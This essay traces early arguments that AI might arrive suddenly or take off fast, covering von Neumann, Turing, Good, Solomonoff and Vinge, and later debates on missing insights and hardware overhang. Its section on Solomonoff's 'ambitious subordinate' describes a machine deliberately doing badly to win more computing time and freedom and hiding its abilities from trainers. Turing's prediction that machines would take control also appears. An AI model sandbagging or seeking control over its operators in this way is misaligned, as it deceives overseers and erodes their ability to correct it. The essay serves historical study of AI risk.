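# Early arguments for a sudden arrival of artificial intelligence and the case for preparing before it arrives

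## What early writers predicted, and what "sudden" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. The first programmable electronic computers ran in the 1940s, and within a few years some of the mathematicians who worked with them were asking what would follow if such a machine came to think as well as a person. A few concluded that machines might reach that level abruptly, or that they would far surpass people soon after reaching it. Fewer still concluded that people should work on the problems of machine intelligence before it existed. John von Neumann, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Ray Solomonoff made the main early statements between 1948 and 1967, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wide audience in the 1990s.

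People have used "sudden" for three different claims about AI. The first is that AI will come soon. The second is that it will arrive abruptly, with machines going from weak to very capable so quickly that nobody gains much experience with the stages between. The third is that AI, once it exists, will go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People now call that transition "takeoff".

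None of these implies the others. Suppose someone could score machines from 0 upward, where 100 means a machine can do any intellectual job an ordinary person can. A score of 400 has no clear meaning, but only the shape of the curve over time matters here. Here are three imaginary histories, all starting in 1950.

| History | Score over the years | Soon? | Abrupt? | Fast takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
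| A | 40 in 1950, then 3 points a year: 100 in 1970, 130 in 1980 | Yes | No | No |
| B | About 5 until 2149, 100 in 2150 after one discovery, 101 in 2160 | No | Yes | No |
| C | Half a point a year from 0 in 1950: 100 in 2150, then doubling every year | No | No | Yes |

People in history A have twenty years to learn from half-capable machines, but they need to start at once. In B, they have two centuries to prepare but get almost no practice. In C, they get plenty of practice with machines weaker than themselves, but it may not help them much with the machines of 2155.

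The claims also need different evidence. The claim that AI is coming soon requires some idea of how quickly research is moving. The claim that it will arrive abruptly requires a reason why half-capable machines would be rare or short-lived. The claim that takeoff will be fast requires a feedback loop in which each better machine speeds up the making of the next.

### What computers could do between 1950 and 1967

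In 1951 computers did arithmetic, and a mathematician planned the whole of each calculation in advance. Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the universal computer in the 1930s, described this practice that May in his BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* He thought imitating a brain would probably require a machine at least a hundred times as large as the computer at Manchester, and nobody knew how to program it.

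Game-playing programs came next. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts (checkers) program in London in 1952, according to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, and a few years later Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote one that improved with practice. Gilbert Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a survey of the field for Fortune magazine, described two routines it used to learn. One stored past positions and their outcomes, and the other adjusted how the program judged a position. The program was soon beating Samuel regularly.

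In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the country's foremost players, and the press took it as a sign that machines would soon be smarter than people. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* includes a later analysis of the game by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer. Nealey had not yet won even the Connecticut championship. He made an elementary blunder, the program blundered in return, and he missed the chance to draw and lost. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world title.

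Theorem proving was more plausibly new. In 1956 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon produced the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs using rules of thumb instead of trying every possibility. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. One of its proofs was more elegant than the original.

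Burck's survey covers most of the other early systems. The same three researchers' General Problem Solver broke a problem into smaller ones and worked on those first. A researcher at MIT used its methods to predict which companies' shares an investment officer would buy, and how many. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a machine loosely modelled on nerve cells, learned to recognise letters and numerals by strengthening the connections that had led to right answers. Other programs answered questions in English about baseball teams or family trees. No chess program played much better than an advanced novice. Each of these systems did one kind of task, and researchers had made little progress in getting any program to form concepts or generalise as people do.

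### What researchers expected

Some of them expected much more, and soon. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave an after-dinner address, written with Newell and published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He told the audience that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover an important new mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Psychologists and mathematicians criticised the speech heavily, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein. Simon still stood by the predictions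 in 1964. Marvin Minsky of MIT told Fortune's readers to expect computers smarter than people in many ways within thirty years.

Samuel was much more doubtful. He accepted that programs would one day tell a machine how to design a more powerful one, which is the feedback that a fast takeoff needs. But he thought no machine could do this until people had shown it how, so human understanding would have to grow first and people would stay ahead. His argument is weak on what counts as showing, since he had taught his own draughts program how to learn rather than how to win, and it came to play better than he did.

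Nearly all of this argument was about when AI would arrive. Simon and Minsky claimed that it would come soon, and Simon expected machines' abilities to grow rapidly, but neither predicted a jump. Both described a range of tasks that would visibly widen. Simon's date was wrong. When the ten years ran out in November 1967, the world chess champion was still a person, and MIT's MacHack VI, which Discover lists as the first computer to play in a chess tournament for people, was far from winning the title.

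### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design some of the first stored-program computers, came to the subject through biology. Animals and plants reproduce, and over time their descendants have become more complicated. He wanted to know how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. At first sight this seems impossible, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of its product plus the rules for assembling it.

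Von Neumann answered with a construction in a few steps in his September 1948 lecture *The general and logical theory of automata*. He imagined automata (self-operating machines) floating in a reservoir full of spare parts.

- Automaton A takes an instruction that describes any automaton and builds what it describes.
- Automaton B copies any instruction.
- A control device, C, makes A build, makes B copy the instruction, puts the copy inside the new automaton and lets it go.
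- Call the three together D, and give D an instruction that describes D itself. It will build another D and hand over a copy of the instruction, so the new machine can do the same again.

This is not circular, because D exists before anyone writes its description. If the instruction also describes another device, F, the machine builds F as well as reproducing itself. Offspring that inherit a chance change in the F part of the instruction can still reproduce, as they could with a harmless mutation.

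Von Neumann concluded from this that, in general, an automaton below some minimum level of complication can only make things simpler than itself, while one above that level can make its equal or something more complex. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he went further and said that above a "critical size", the building of automata by automata, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". Luke Muehlhauser quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about danger from AI. Von Neumann guessed that the critical size was large, perhaps millions of elementary parts, when the biggest computer of the day, the ENIAC, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes.

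Of the three claims, this comes closest to a fast takeoff, though it is not the same idea. Von Neumann gave no date, so he was not predicting that AI would come soon. His explosion happens over generations of machines, and he did not specify how long a generation takes, so it might be a week or a million years. The machines grow in complexity, which he admitted he could not yet define, rather than in intelligence. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* argues that the real aim of the Illinois lectures was a theory of life, in which the threshold marks the point where evolution by natural selection becomes possible. The construction also lacks a step that a forecast about AI would need. A more complex product needs a longer instruction, and the machine only copies the instructions it has. In nature, mutation and selection slowly supply the new instructions. An intelligent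 machine might write them on purpose, but von Neumann's automata are not intelligent.

Von Neumann did not conclude that arrival would be abrupt, though a threshold might also suggest this, since adding the last few parts would be enough to cross it.

### Turing on being overtaken

Turing also described a threshold in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a big enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds are like the small pile because an idea put into them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are "supercritical" and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether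 a machine could be supercritical too, but left the question open. He said the comparison was meant to encourage belief and was not a convincing argument.

Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a lecture for The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He gave his reasons in one sentence: machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These are real advantages, because a machine could keep the skills that human experts have to teach again to every generation. But Turing gave no rate, so "not take long" could mean a year or a century, and he did not suggest in the lecture that the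 machines would design their successors.

This is a claim that takeoff would be fast, not that AI would come soon. In his radio talk of May 1951, Turing said that if machines ever surpassed people, it would almost certainly happen within the next thousand years, a danger "remote but not astronomically remote". He thought it probable that by the end of the twentieth century a machine could answer typed questions so well that a judge would find it extremely hard to tell the machine from a man. By January 1952 he was more cautious and expected it to take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. These dates don't fit together neatly, but none of them was close.

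Turing did not predict an abrupt arrival either. In the 1950 paper he estimated that sixty people, writing program code at his own speed, might finish a machine able to play the imitation game in about fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded. That seemed slow to him, so he proposed to program something like a child's mind and teach it. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as bringing up a human child, and the first attempts to fail. Under either plan, people would work every day for years with half-capable machines, so Turing's view looks much like history C.

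### How few people wrote about it

These statements came from a few writers and don't represent the expert opinion of their time. For the years from 1945 to 1969, Muehlhauser's timeline lists six people: von Neumann, Turing, Good, a writer called Cade who in 1966 foresaw nations handing their policy over to machines, and two fiction writers. Muehlhauser calls the list incomplete, and it leaves out Solomonoff and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who warned in 1960 that people might be too slow to correct a fast machine. Adding them makes only eight people in twenty-five years. Most of the argument in those years was over whether machines could think at all, and Proudfoot describes Turing as almost alone in arguing that they could. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of work on catastrophic risk from AI, judge nearly everything written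 on human-level AI before 2000 extremely speculative. That seems fair for the 1950s, because von Neumann had a construction and Turing had some analogies, but neither had any data on how fast machines improve.

Good and Solomonoff took the argument further in the 1960s. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. He argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, would design still better machines and so bring on an "intelligence explosion". His argument predicted a fast takeoff and gave a specific mechanism for it.

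The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff founded a general mathematical theory of prediction from data and took part in the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. In a 1967 report, he claimed that machine intelligence might arrive abruptly, which von Neumann and Turing had not claimed, and he wanted people to think about its problems before it arrived.

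## Solomonoff's 1967 warning of a sudden arrival

In July 1967 Rockford Research, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, issued a technical report by Ray Solomonoff, *Inductive Inference Research Status, Spring 1967*. Most of it was about the mathematics of prediction. His own summary of the report, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, also lists some ideas on communicating with animals and supervising very intelligent machines.

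The warning comes in the first section. Dowe (2013) quotes it in *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*, a volume of papers in Solomonoff's memory. Solomonoff wrote that "the dangers posed are very serious and the problems very difficult", and that "a large number of intelligent humans" should give these problems a lot of thought before they arise. He added that he felt "the realization of artificial intelligence will be a sudden occurrence".

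Solomonoff's warning is about AI arriving abruptly, not about takeoff. It does not mean that AI was close, since asking many people to think about the problems beforehand would have little point if there were no time left to do it.

Solomonoff called this a feeling. The argument below is a reconstruction from his research programme, and he may have had other reasons.

### One method for every kind of problem

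By about the age of sixteen, Solomonoff was captivated by the idea of a general technique for solving all problems, according to *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, a biography by his widow, Grace Solomonoff (2026). He cared less about past discoveries than about how people had made them, and wondered whether one method could lead scientists to all scientific truths.

Solomonoff took this idea to the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. Many other participants favoured programs that used logic on particular tasks, such as the Logic Theorist. *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956) instead described a machine that would learn from examples. He expected a single learning method, trained on a series of problems, to lead to theorem proving, chess and the use of English, and he thought the machine could also work on improving itself.

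If researchers write separate programs for playing draughts, proving theorems and answering questions about baseball, outsiders can see progress as the list of tasks grows. If researchers are instead looking for one general method, the list may stay nearly empty until they find it.

### Prediction by short programs

In 1960 Solomonoff found the theory that became the centre of his work. He set it out at length in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) and its second part. The theory gives the probability of each possible next symbol in a sequence, given the symbols before it.

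Many explanations can fit the same data, so the theory needs a way to weigh them. Solomonoff treated each explanation as a program for a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Imagine tossing a coin to choose the program's bits, its 0s and 1s. Any particular program of N bits has a chance of 2^-N of coming up, so short programs are likelier than long ones. The probability of a sequence x on a machine M is the sum of these chances:

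$$P_M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-|s_i(x)|}$$

Here the $s_i(x)$ are all the programs whose output begins with x, and $|s_i(x)|$ is the length of each in bits. The sum counts each program only up to the point where it has printed x.

Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol in a sequence x by comparing the probability of x followed by 0 with that of x followed by 1. Suppose x is 01010101 and only two programs produce it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the odds are 8 to 1 that the next symbol is 0. The method counts every program that fits the sequence, not just the shortest, so if nine different 13-bit programs all continued with a 1, together they would outweigh the 10-bit program and the odds would be 9 to 8 in favour of 1.

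The method is the same whether the symbols encode the weather, English text or chess games. In the 1967 report, Solomonoff showed that his theories give the correct probabilities for future symbols if the sequence is long enough. In 1978 he published a limit on the total error, which Dowe reproduces. If it takes k bits to describe the process that generates the data, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities should add up to no more than (k/2) ln 2, however long the sequence runs. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 347, which averages less than 0.0004 per prediction over a million predictions.

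By 1967 Solomonoff had good reason to think he knew what a fully general learner should do, but he had no practical way to do it. As Vitányi notes in *A General System for Machine Learning*, nobody can compute the universal distribution. Some programs run forever without printing x, and Turing had proved that no general procedure can identify them all. A real machine can only search for good programs in the time it has.

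### Conceptual jumps and training sequences

How long the search takes depends on what the machine already knows. Solomonoff described a machine that estimates, for each candidate solution, the probability p that it will work and the time t needed to generate and test it. The machine tries the candidates with the lowest t/p first, so it will find any given solution in less than twice that solution's t/p. He called t/p the "conceptual jump size" because it measures how long it takes to reach a new idea from the ideas the machine already has.

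In an invented example, a machine tests a million candidates a second and builds them from a set of 16 basic instructions, all equally likely. A solution eight instructions long is one of 16^8 possibilities, or about 4.3 billion, so its jump size is about 72 minutes. A solution sixteen instructions long has a jump size of about 585,000 years.

A training sequence avoids this. It is a series of problems ordered so that solving each one makes the next easier. For example, the long solution might consist of two halves, each of which solves a simpler problem by itself.

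1. The trainer sets the first simple problem. The jump size is 72 minutes, and the machine keeps the answer as a seventeenth instruction.
2. The trainer sets the second simple problem. The jump size is now nearly two hours, because there is one more instruction to try at each place. The answer becomes an eighteenth instruction.
3. The trainer sets the hard problem. Its solution is now just two instructions long, one of 324 possibilities, and the jump size is less than a thousandth of a second.

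Together, the three jumps take about three hours instead of 585,000 years. Solomonoff's example, which Dowe quotes, was that Newton's laws were much easier to reach from Kepler's laws of planetary motion than they would have been from raw observations.

Solomonoff was writing about the size of a "conceptual jump" in 1961 and about training sequences in 1962, before his 1967 warning, but the precise version came later. The mathematician Leonid Levin published his search procedure in 1973. Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* quotes Solomonoff as saying that before he met Levin, he had used t/p only as a rough estimate, with no proof that a search could achieve it. The idea could therefore have supported an intuition in 1967, but he could not yet have based a calculation on it.

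### How years of little progress could end at once

Suppose that intelligence does depend mainly on one general method, and that nobody has a practical version of it. Researchers may be getting closer without having built a half-intelligent machine. Once someone finds a practical version, the same machine can take up any subject for which people can write a training sequence, without anyone inventing a new kind of program each time. Its abilities could then grow in many subjects at once.

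The jump size of the hard problem in the example, meaning the time the machine would need to solve it, falls sharply with training. It is 585,000 years when the machine has neither half of the solution, 33 hours when it has one half, and under a thousandth of a second when it has both. Someone who gave the machine an hour on this problem before the two lessons, and another hour after each one, would very probably see it fail twice and then succeed instantly, although it had learned something useful from each lesson.

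According to Grace Solomonoff, Pac-Man interested Ray Solomonoff because a player may get only slightly better over many games and then suddenly much better. He thought the player had unconsciously switched to a new way of playing. This is only an analogy for a sudden arrival of AI, since getting better at one game is far from general intelligence.

The machine might also speed up its own learning. In 1968 Solomonoff wrote that he would like machines to "learn to improve their operation after working on a set of problems". By 2002 he had designed a system in which updating the system was the same kind of problem it normally solved, so a trainer could assign the update as an ordinary exercise.

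### Where the reasoning is weak

Solomonoff's own theory fits the argument poorly. It was a single, very general discovery, the kind that should have set off a sudden arrival, yet seven years later there was no intelligent machine. Grace Solomonoff writes that even now people have seldom used Levin's search on real problems, and that the limit it sets on search time can be very large. Decades of engineering may separate a general theory from a working machine. The arrival would be abrupt only if the practical method also came more or less all at once.

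Artificial intelligence might not arrive suddenly, because people can approximate the ideal predictor. Solomonoff himself proposed to use "a set of approximations of increasing power" for practical work. People can build and study each approximation, from crude ones that predict badly to better ones that predict less badly. This would give them partly capable machines first, which a sudden arrival is supposed to rule out.

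Training sequences are also a problem for the argument, because they are meant to keep the jumps small. In Solomonoff's later plans the machine starts out like an infant and gets easy problems first, so its trainers would see plenty of it while it was still weak. They would also have to write the problems, and he said that for some versions of the system this could become as difficult as teaching people. Writing a training sequence for things that nobody knows yet is even harder. His nephew Alex, a mathematician, suggested running short searches on whatever data the trainer can find, but expected that to be very slow.

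However, a fast enough computer might get through the whole training course in a few days, too little time for anyone to learn much from watching. That could happen if the trainers had the complete course ready before the machine was. But trainers usually find out which problems work by trying them on a machine, which would give them the experience anyway.

Solomonoff's later estimates also implied a less abrupt arrival. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) estimated that the general theory was one to fifty years away and that it would take another five to ten years before machines could improve themselves. His programme shows how a sudden arrival could happen, but it gives much less reason to think that one is likely.

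### The ambitious subordinate

Section 6 of Solomonoff's 1967 report, "The Problem of the Ambitious Subordinate", gives an example of the problems he wanted people to consider early. He compared supervising a very intelligent machine to managing an employee who wants more power. Dowe describes ways the machine could gain control over its operator, such as doing badly on purpose. Solomonoff also proposed a remedy for the machine version of the problem.

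If an operator gives a machine more computing time and more freedom whenever its results get worse, a machine that would benefit from having more of both can get them by failing. The operator can't easily tell whether it is failing on purpose, because he is using it for work that he could not do himself, and a problem that is too hard looks much the same as a machine that isn't trying.

Deliberate failure would also disrupt Solomonoff's training method. A trainer chooses the next problem by estimating how big a jump the machine can make. If the machine hides what it can do, the trainer will underestimate it and keep setting it easy problems.

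This problem fits with his worry about a sudden arrival. A weak machine can't play this trick, because it would need some understanding of how its operator reacts. People who had worked only with weak machines would be used to taking a bad result at face value, and might keep doing so with the first machine able to deceive them.

The comparison doesn't explain why a machine would seek power. An ambitious employee already wants it, but power has no obvious use for a machine that only predicts symbols. Solomonoff later worked on problems in which a machine must find the highest-scoring answer within a time limit. Control over its operator might help such a machine if it led to more time or a higher score. So whether a machine would seek power depends on what people build it to do as well as on how intelligent it is.

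### The student conference and later readers

Solomonoff had tried to start a discussion of this kind long before 1967. As a third-year student at the University of Chicago, he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, then the usual name for the study of thinking machines. Nobody responded, according to Grace Solomonoff's biography. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, date his physics studies there to 1946–1950, which would put the call in about 1949.

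The story is a little uncertain. In an earlier version of the biography, *Events Foreseen; Ray Solmonoff and his Theory of Probabilistic Prediction* (2020), Grace Solomonoff dated the attempt to around 1950 and described it as an effort to gather scientists interested in thinking machines. She did not mention dangers. She met him in 1969, so she must have relied on his papers or on what he told her. Neither version explains which dangers he had in mind. Dartmouth's student newspaper, reporting on a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, said he often thought about technology making weapons easier to produce. That danger comes from people misusing machines, not from a machine working against its operator, as with the ambitious subordinate.

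Dowe thinks the 1967 passage "more than hints at the technological singularity", a term he uses loosely for the point when machines become as smart as people. He connects the passage with Solomonoff's 1962 work on self-improving machines and with the 1985 paper. The connection is reasonable, but it makes the 1967 claim sound more like a forecast of runaway growth than it was.

Solomonoff made a forecast about the singularity in a lecture in the 2000s. The cost of computing was then halving about every 18 months, and he said the move toward the singularity would begin once AI played a significant part in shortening that time. He would be "much surprised if it took as much as 20 years" for the singularity to occur. This forecast is about takeoff, and it could be true even if the first capable machines arrived gradually.

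In his preface, Dowe also suggested that the thought and discussion Solomonoff had asked for in 1967 might start now, 46 years later. His volume contains more than thirty papers, mostly on prediction, statistics and computation. Judging by the titles, only J. Storrs Hall's *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI* is about how soon or how fast AI might come. In 2026 Grace Solomonoff wrote that people were only now hearing the call her husband had made as a student, since the arrival of large AI models such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

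## Why the last step to machine intelligence might be small

Solomonoff gave no reasons for his feeling that artificial intelligence would arrive suddenly, but Good had published one five years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good argued that once people could build a machine with the mind of a small lizard, they would need little more than money to build one with the mind of Isaac Newton.

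This argument is about the step up to human ability, not how machines might improve themselves afterwards. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) treats the two as separate hypotheses, "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath".

### Good's lizard

Good's reasoning runs as follows.

1. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors had human form for only about a million of them.
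2. Nearly all the work therefore came before people existed. The main problem is to give a machine a small lizard's latent intelligence, which would not be enough for a game of draughts.
3. A lizard's handicap is its small brain. Whoever can build the lizard machine can probably build one with a baby's latent intelligence, at many times the expense.
4. A small percentage on top of that cost buys a baby Newton, or better.
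5. People then educate the machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected an explosion in science to follow.

Good seems to have used "latent intelligence" to mean what a brain could learn, since Newton knew no more physics at birth than any other baby.

The lizard machine would score close to 0 on the scale from 0 to 100 used earlier for imaginary histories, and nobody would have a use for it. Yet the discoveries needed to reach the human level would already have been made. If a government funded the baby machine at once, outsiders would see machine intelligence go from near 0 to the human level in the time it took to build and teach that machine. If the funding took twenty years to arrive, they would see gradual progress through machines of intermediate size. Good's argument therefore allows for an abrupt arrival, but how abrupt depends on the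 funding.

The argument is weakest where it moves from lizard to baby. The million years spent in human form are only a thirtieth of one per cent of a three-billion-year history, which suggests that little separates people from their ape-like ancestors. But the ancestors of lizards and of people split more than 300 million years ago, about a tenth of that history. Good tried to explain this larger gap by saying that lizards mainly lack brain size, but he gave no evidence. Years are also a poor measure of difficulty. Natural selection may take a long time to produce something because it is hard, or because no animal gained much from having it.

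Good guessed that 1978 would be the year all this happened. He expected the machine to be expensive because the human cerebral cortex has about 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. But he thought he might have overestimated the cost, since electronic parts would be about a million times as fast as neurons. If each part could do the work of a million dendrites by handling them in turn, a million parts could do the work of the cortex's trillion dendrites, though the machine would still need enough memory to keep track of them all.

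Good also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired. He suggested in a note that there might be a ceiling because a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, as a business or a country can be too large. That might explain why people are not much more intelligent. Good preferred a different explanation, that heads can't get bigger without making people top-heavy and neurons can't get smaller without too much noise. The limit on head size doesn't apply to machines, and he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

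In another note, he reports that R. A. Fairthorne had warned him privately that experiments on artificial neural networks might be very misleading if the networks had too few components. If Fairthorne was right, researchers with small machines could not tell how close they were to a capable large one, so it might arrive abruptly.

Good's date was wrong by decades, and he also got the order of events wrong. Programs could already play draughts in 1962, which no lizard can do, and chatbots later learned to write fluent prose and solve hard mathematical problems without first being taught to run, climb or catch a fly. Physical skills still lag. In *AI in 2030*, the research group Epoch AI expects the physical parts of scientific research to advance less by 2030 than the digital parts.

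A defender of Good could say that he meant a lizard's capacity to learn, not its ability to move. On that reading, his argument holds up better. He thought ordinary programming might not be enough, and that builders might need random-looking networks of simple units, trained like a baby, with reward and punishment and later through conversation. Researchers did settle on networks that learn, and then spent much more money on bigger ones. But these networks learned from text that people had already written, which evolving animals did not have. Good also expected machines at the stage before research mathematics to be useless, but the networks were already doing useful work with language in many products.

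### One missing insight

A related argument assumes that the builders of machine intelligence lack one idea, rather than money as in Good's argument. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by a group that studies how technologies progress, describes this argument but rejects it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of things people can.) The argument is that if intelligence is simple, researchers might find it in a few steps or even one, and since it is also very valuable, each step should bring a huge improvement. Solomonoff made the same assumption when he searched for a single method of solving all problems.

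Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't have. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into a rather small genome. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex does it, so at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

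Byrnes expects the last step to be very small. He guesses that once a system of the new kind does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will take it to superintelligence, by which he means figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields. Sixty researchers could do 30 person-years of work in six months. He also guesses that a machine of human ability and speed could run, and even be trained, on a single gaming graphics card.

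The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable idea already. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a "secret sauce" has been uncommon historically, and that past AI systems have depended relatively little on key insights. AI Impacts adds that people have invented many simple things, mostly without a great jump, so anyone who expects one from AI has to explain why intelligence should be unusually simple.

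Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs of great commercial value are rare, but he points to some that could have come years earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. An idea can also be very hard to find even if it looks elegant in hindsight. Byrnes recalls that people were confused for decades about how to work out causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

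Progress in language models weakens his case but doesn't refute it. As an example of what they will never do, he gives founding a company and building it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, so they could become very useful before reaching that limit. But the more jobs language models learn to do, the fewer are left for a missing insight to add all at once.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* made a stronger objection. New methods usually work badly at first and need far more computing power than they will later. So more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a huge cluster of computers should be able to train a clumsier system of the same type, good enough to automate large parts of AI research. People would then see superintelligence coming. Byrnes would have to reply that only a few person-years of research separate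 the clumsy version from the efficient one, which would shrink the year to weeks. The disagreement therefore depends largely on his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, which he offers as a guess. He contrasts it with AI 2027, a well-known scenario for language models in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated a similar point in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that every invention has forerunners, but denies that they have to be useful or last long. He wrote that an almost critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

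Christiano answers that if generality is worth having, designers will accept any general system they can build, even one that is slow, expensive and not very clever. The first general systems should therefore appear early and be weak. Yudkowsky found this very plausible, but shifted the argument from ideas to hardware by asking what happens when the company behind such a system gives it a hundred times as much computing power.

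### Vinge's surprised researchers

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

He thought it would probably be foolish to expect human-level machines before hardware was as powerful as a brain. He expected software to be harder still, with "lots of false starts and experimentation", so intelligent machines would probably not arrive until hardware was well past the brain's level. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could put such hardware ten orders of magnitude away.

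Vinge expected the decisive event to be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined them exclaiming, "But all our previous models were catatonic!" after they had only adjusted some parameters. This is an extreme case of abrupt arrival, because researchers can learn nothing about a capable model from a catatonic one.

The line is closer to a scene from one of his novels than to an argument. Vinge gave no reason why every earlier model should be useless, and elsewhere in the paper he expected plenty of warning signs, with machines taking over higher and higher levels of work. The models that researchers actually adjusted in the years before 2026 were far from catatonic. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, had only a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", but he also judged it better than a chimpanzee at a wide variety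 of problems involving text. Researchers could still be surprised by how much a new model can do, but they had good reason to expect it to do something.

### Computers waiting for software

If software is the last part of machine intelligence to be developed, a great deal of computing power may already exist by then. People call this a hardware overhang. It matters because a program is easy to copy once it exists.

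Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that the chips OpenAI used to run its models could do about 10^25 operations a day. Suppose OpenAI had no useful AI, and then found a program that was as capable as a skilled worker and needed 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain.

- One copy running all day needs 10^15 × 86,400 operations, or about 8.6 × 10^19.
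- The chips can therefore run about 116,000 copies at once.
- The copies don't sleep. Each does three eight-hour shifts a day, so together they do the work of about 347,000 people.
- Suppose someone had found the same program ten years earlier, and that computing power had doubled every year since. The chips of that time would have run only 113 copies.

In this example, the ten-year delay means the company starts with about a thousand times as many artificial workers. It goes from none to hundreds of thousands as fast as it can load the software.

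The estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, and a different method gives a much larger number of workers. Epoch AI also compared the amount of text that OpenAI's models produced, about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, with the amount needed to do a person's daily work. That gave the equivalent of about 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million, but only for tasks that AI could already do. The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company at the end of 2027 will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its computing power.

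AI Impacts considers this whole argument confused because the example supposes that OpenAI had no useful AI. An overhang can only multiply a jump in software that has some other cause. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of computers, but little changes because those computers already have one that is only slightly worse. Similarly, if the chips in the example were already running a program that did 95% as much work, the new program would add the equivalent of only about 5,800 copies.

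By 2026 the chips were already in use. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, in June 2026 the heaviest 1% of daily users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day on Codex, the company's tool for delegating work to AI agents. That requires at least three agents working at once. A better model would replace a weaker one in jobs like these.

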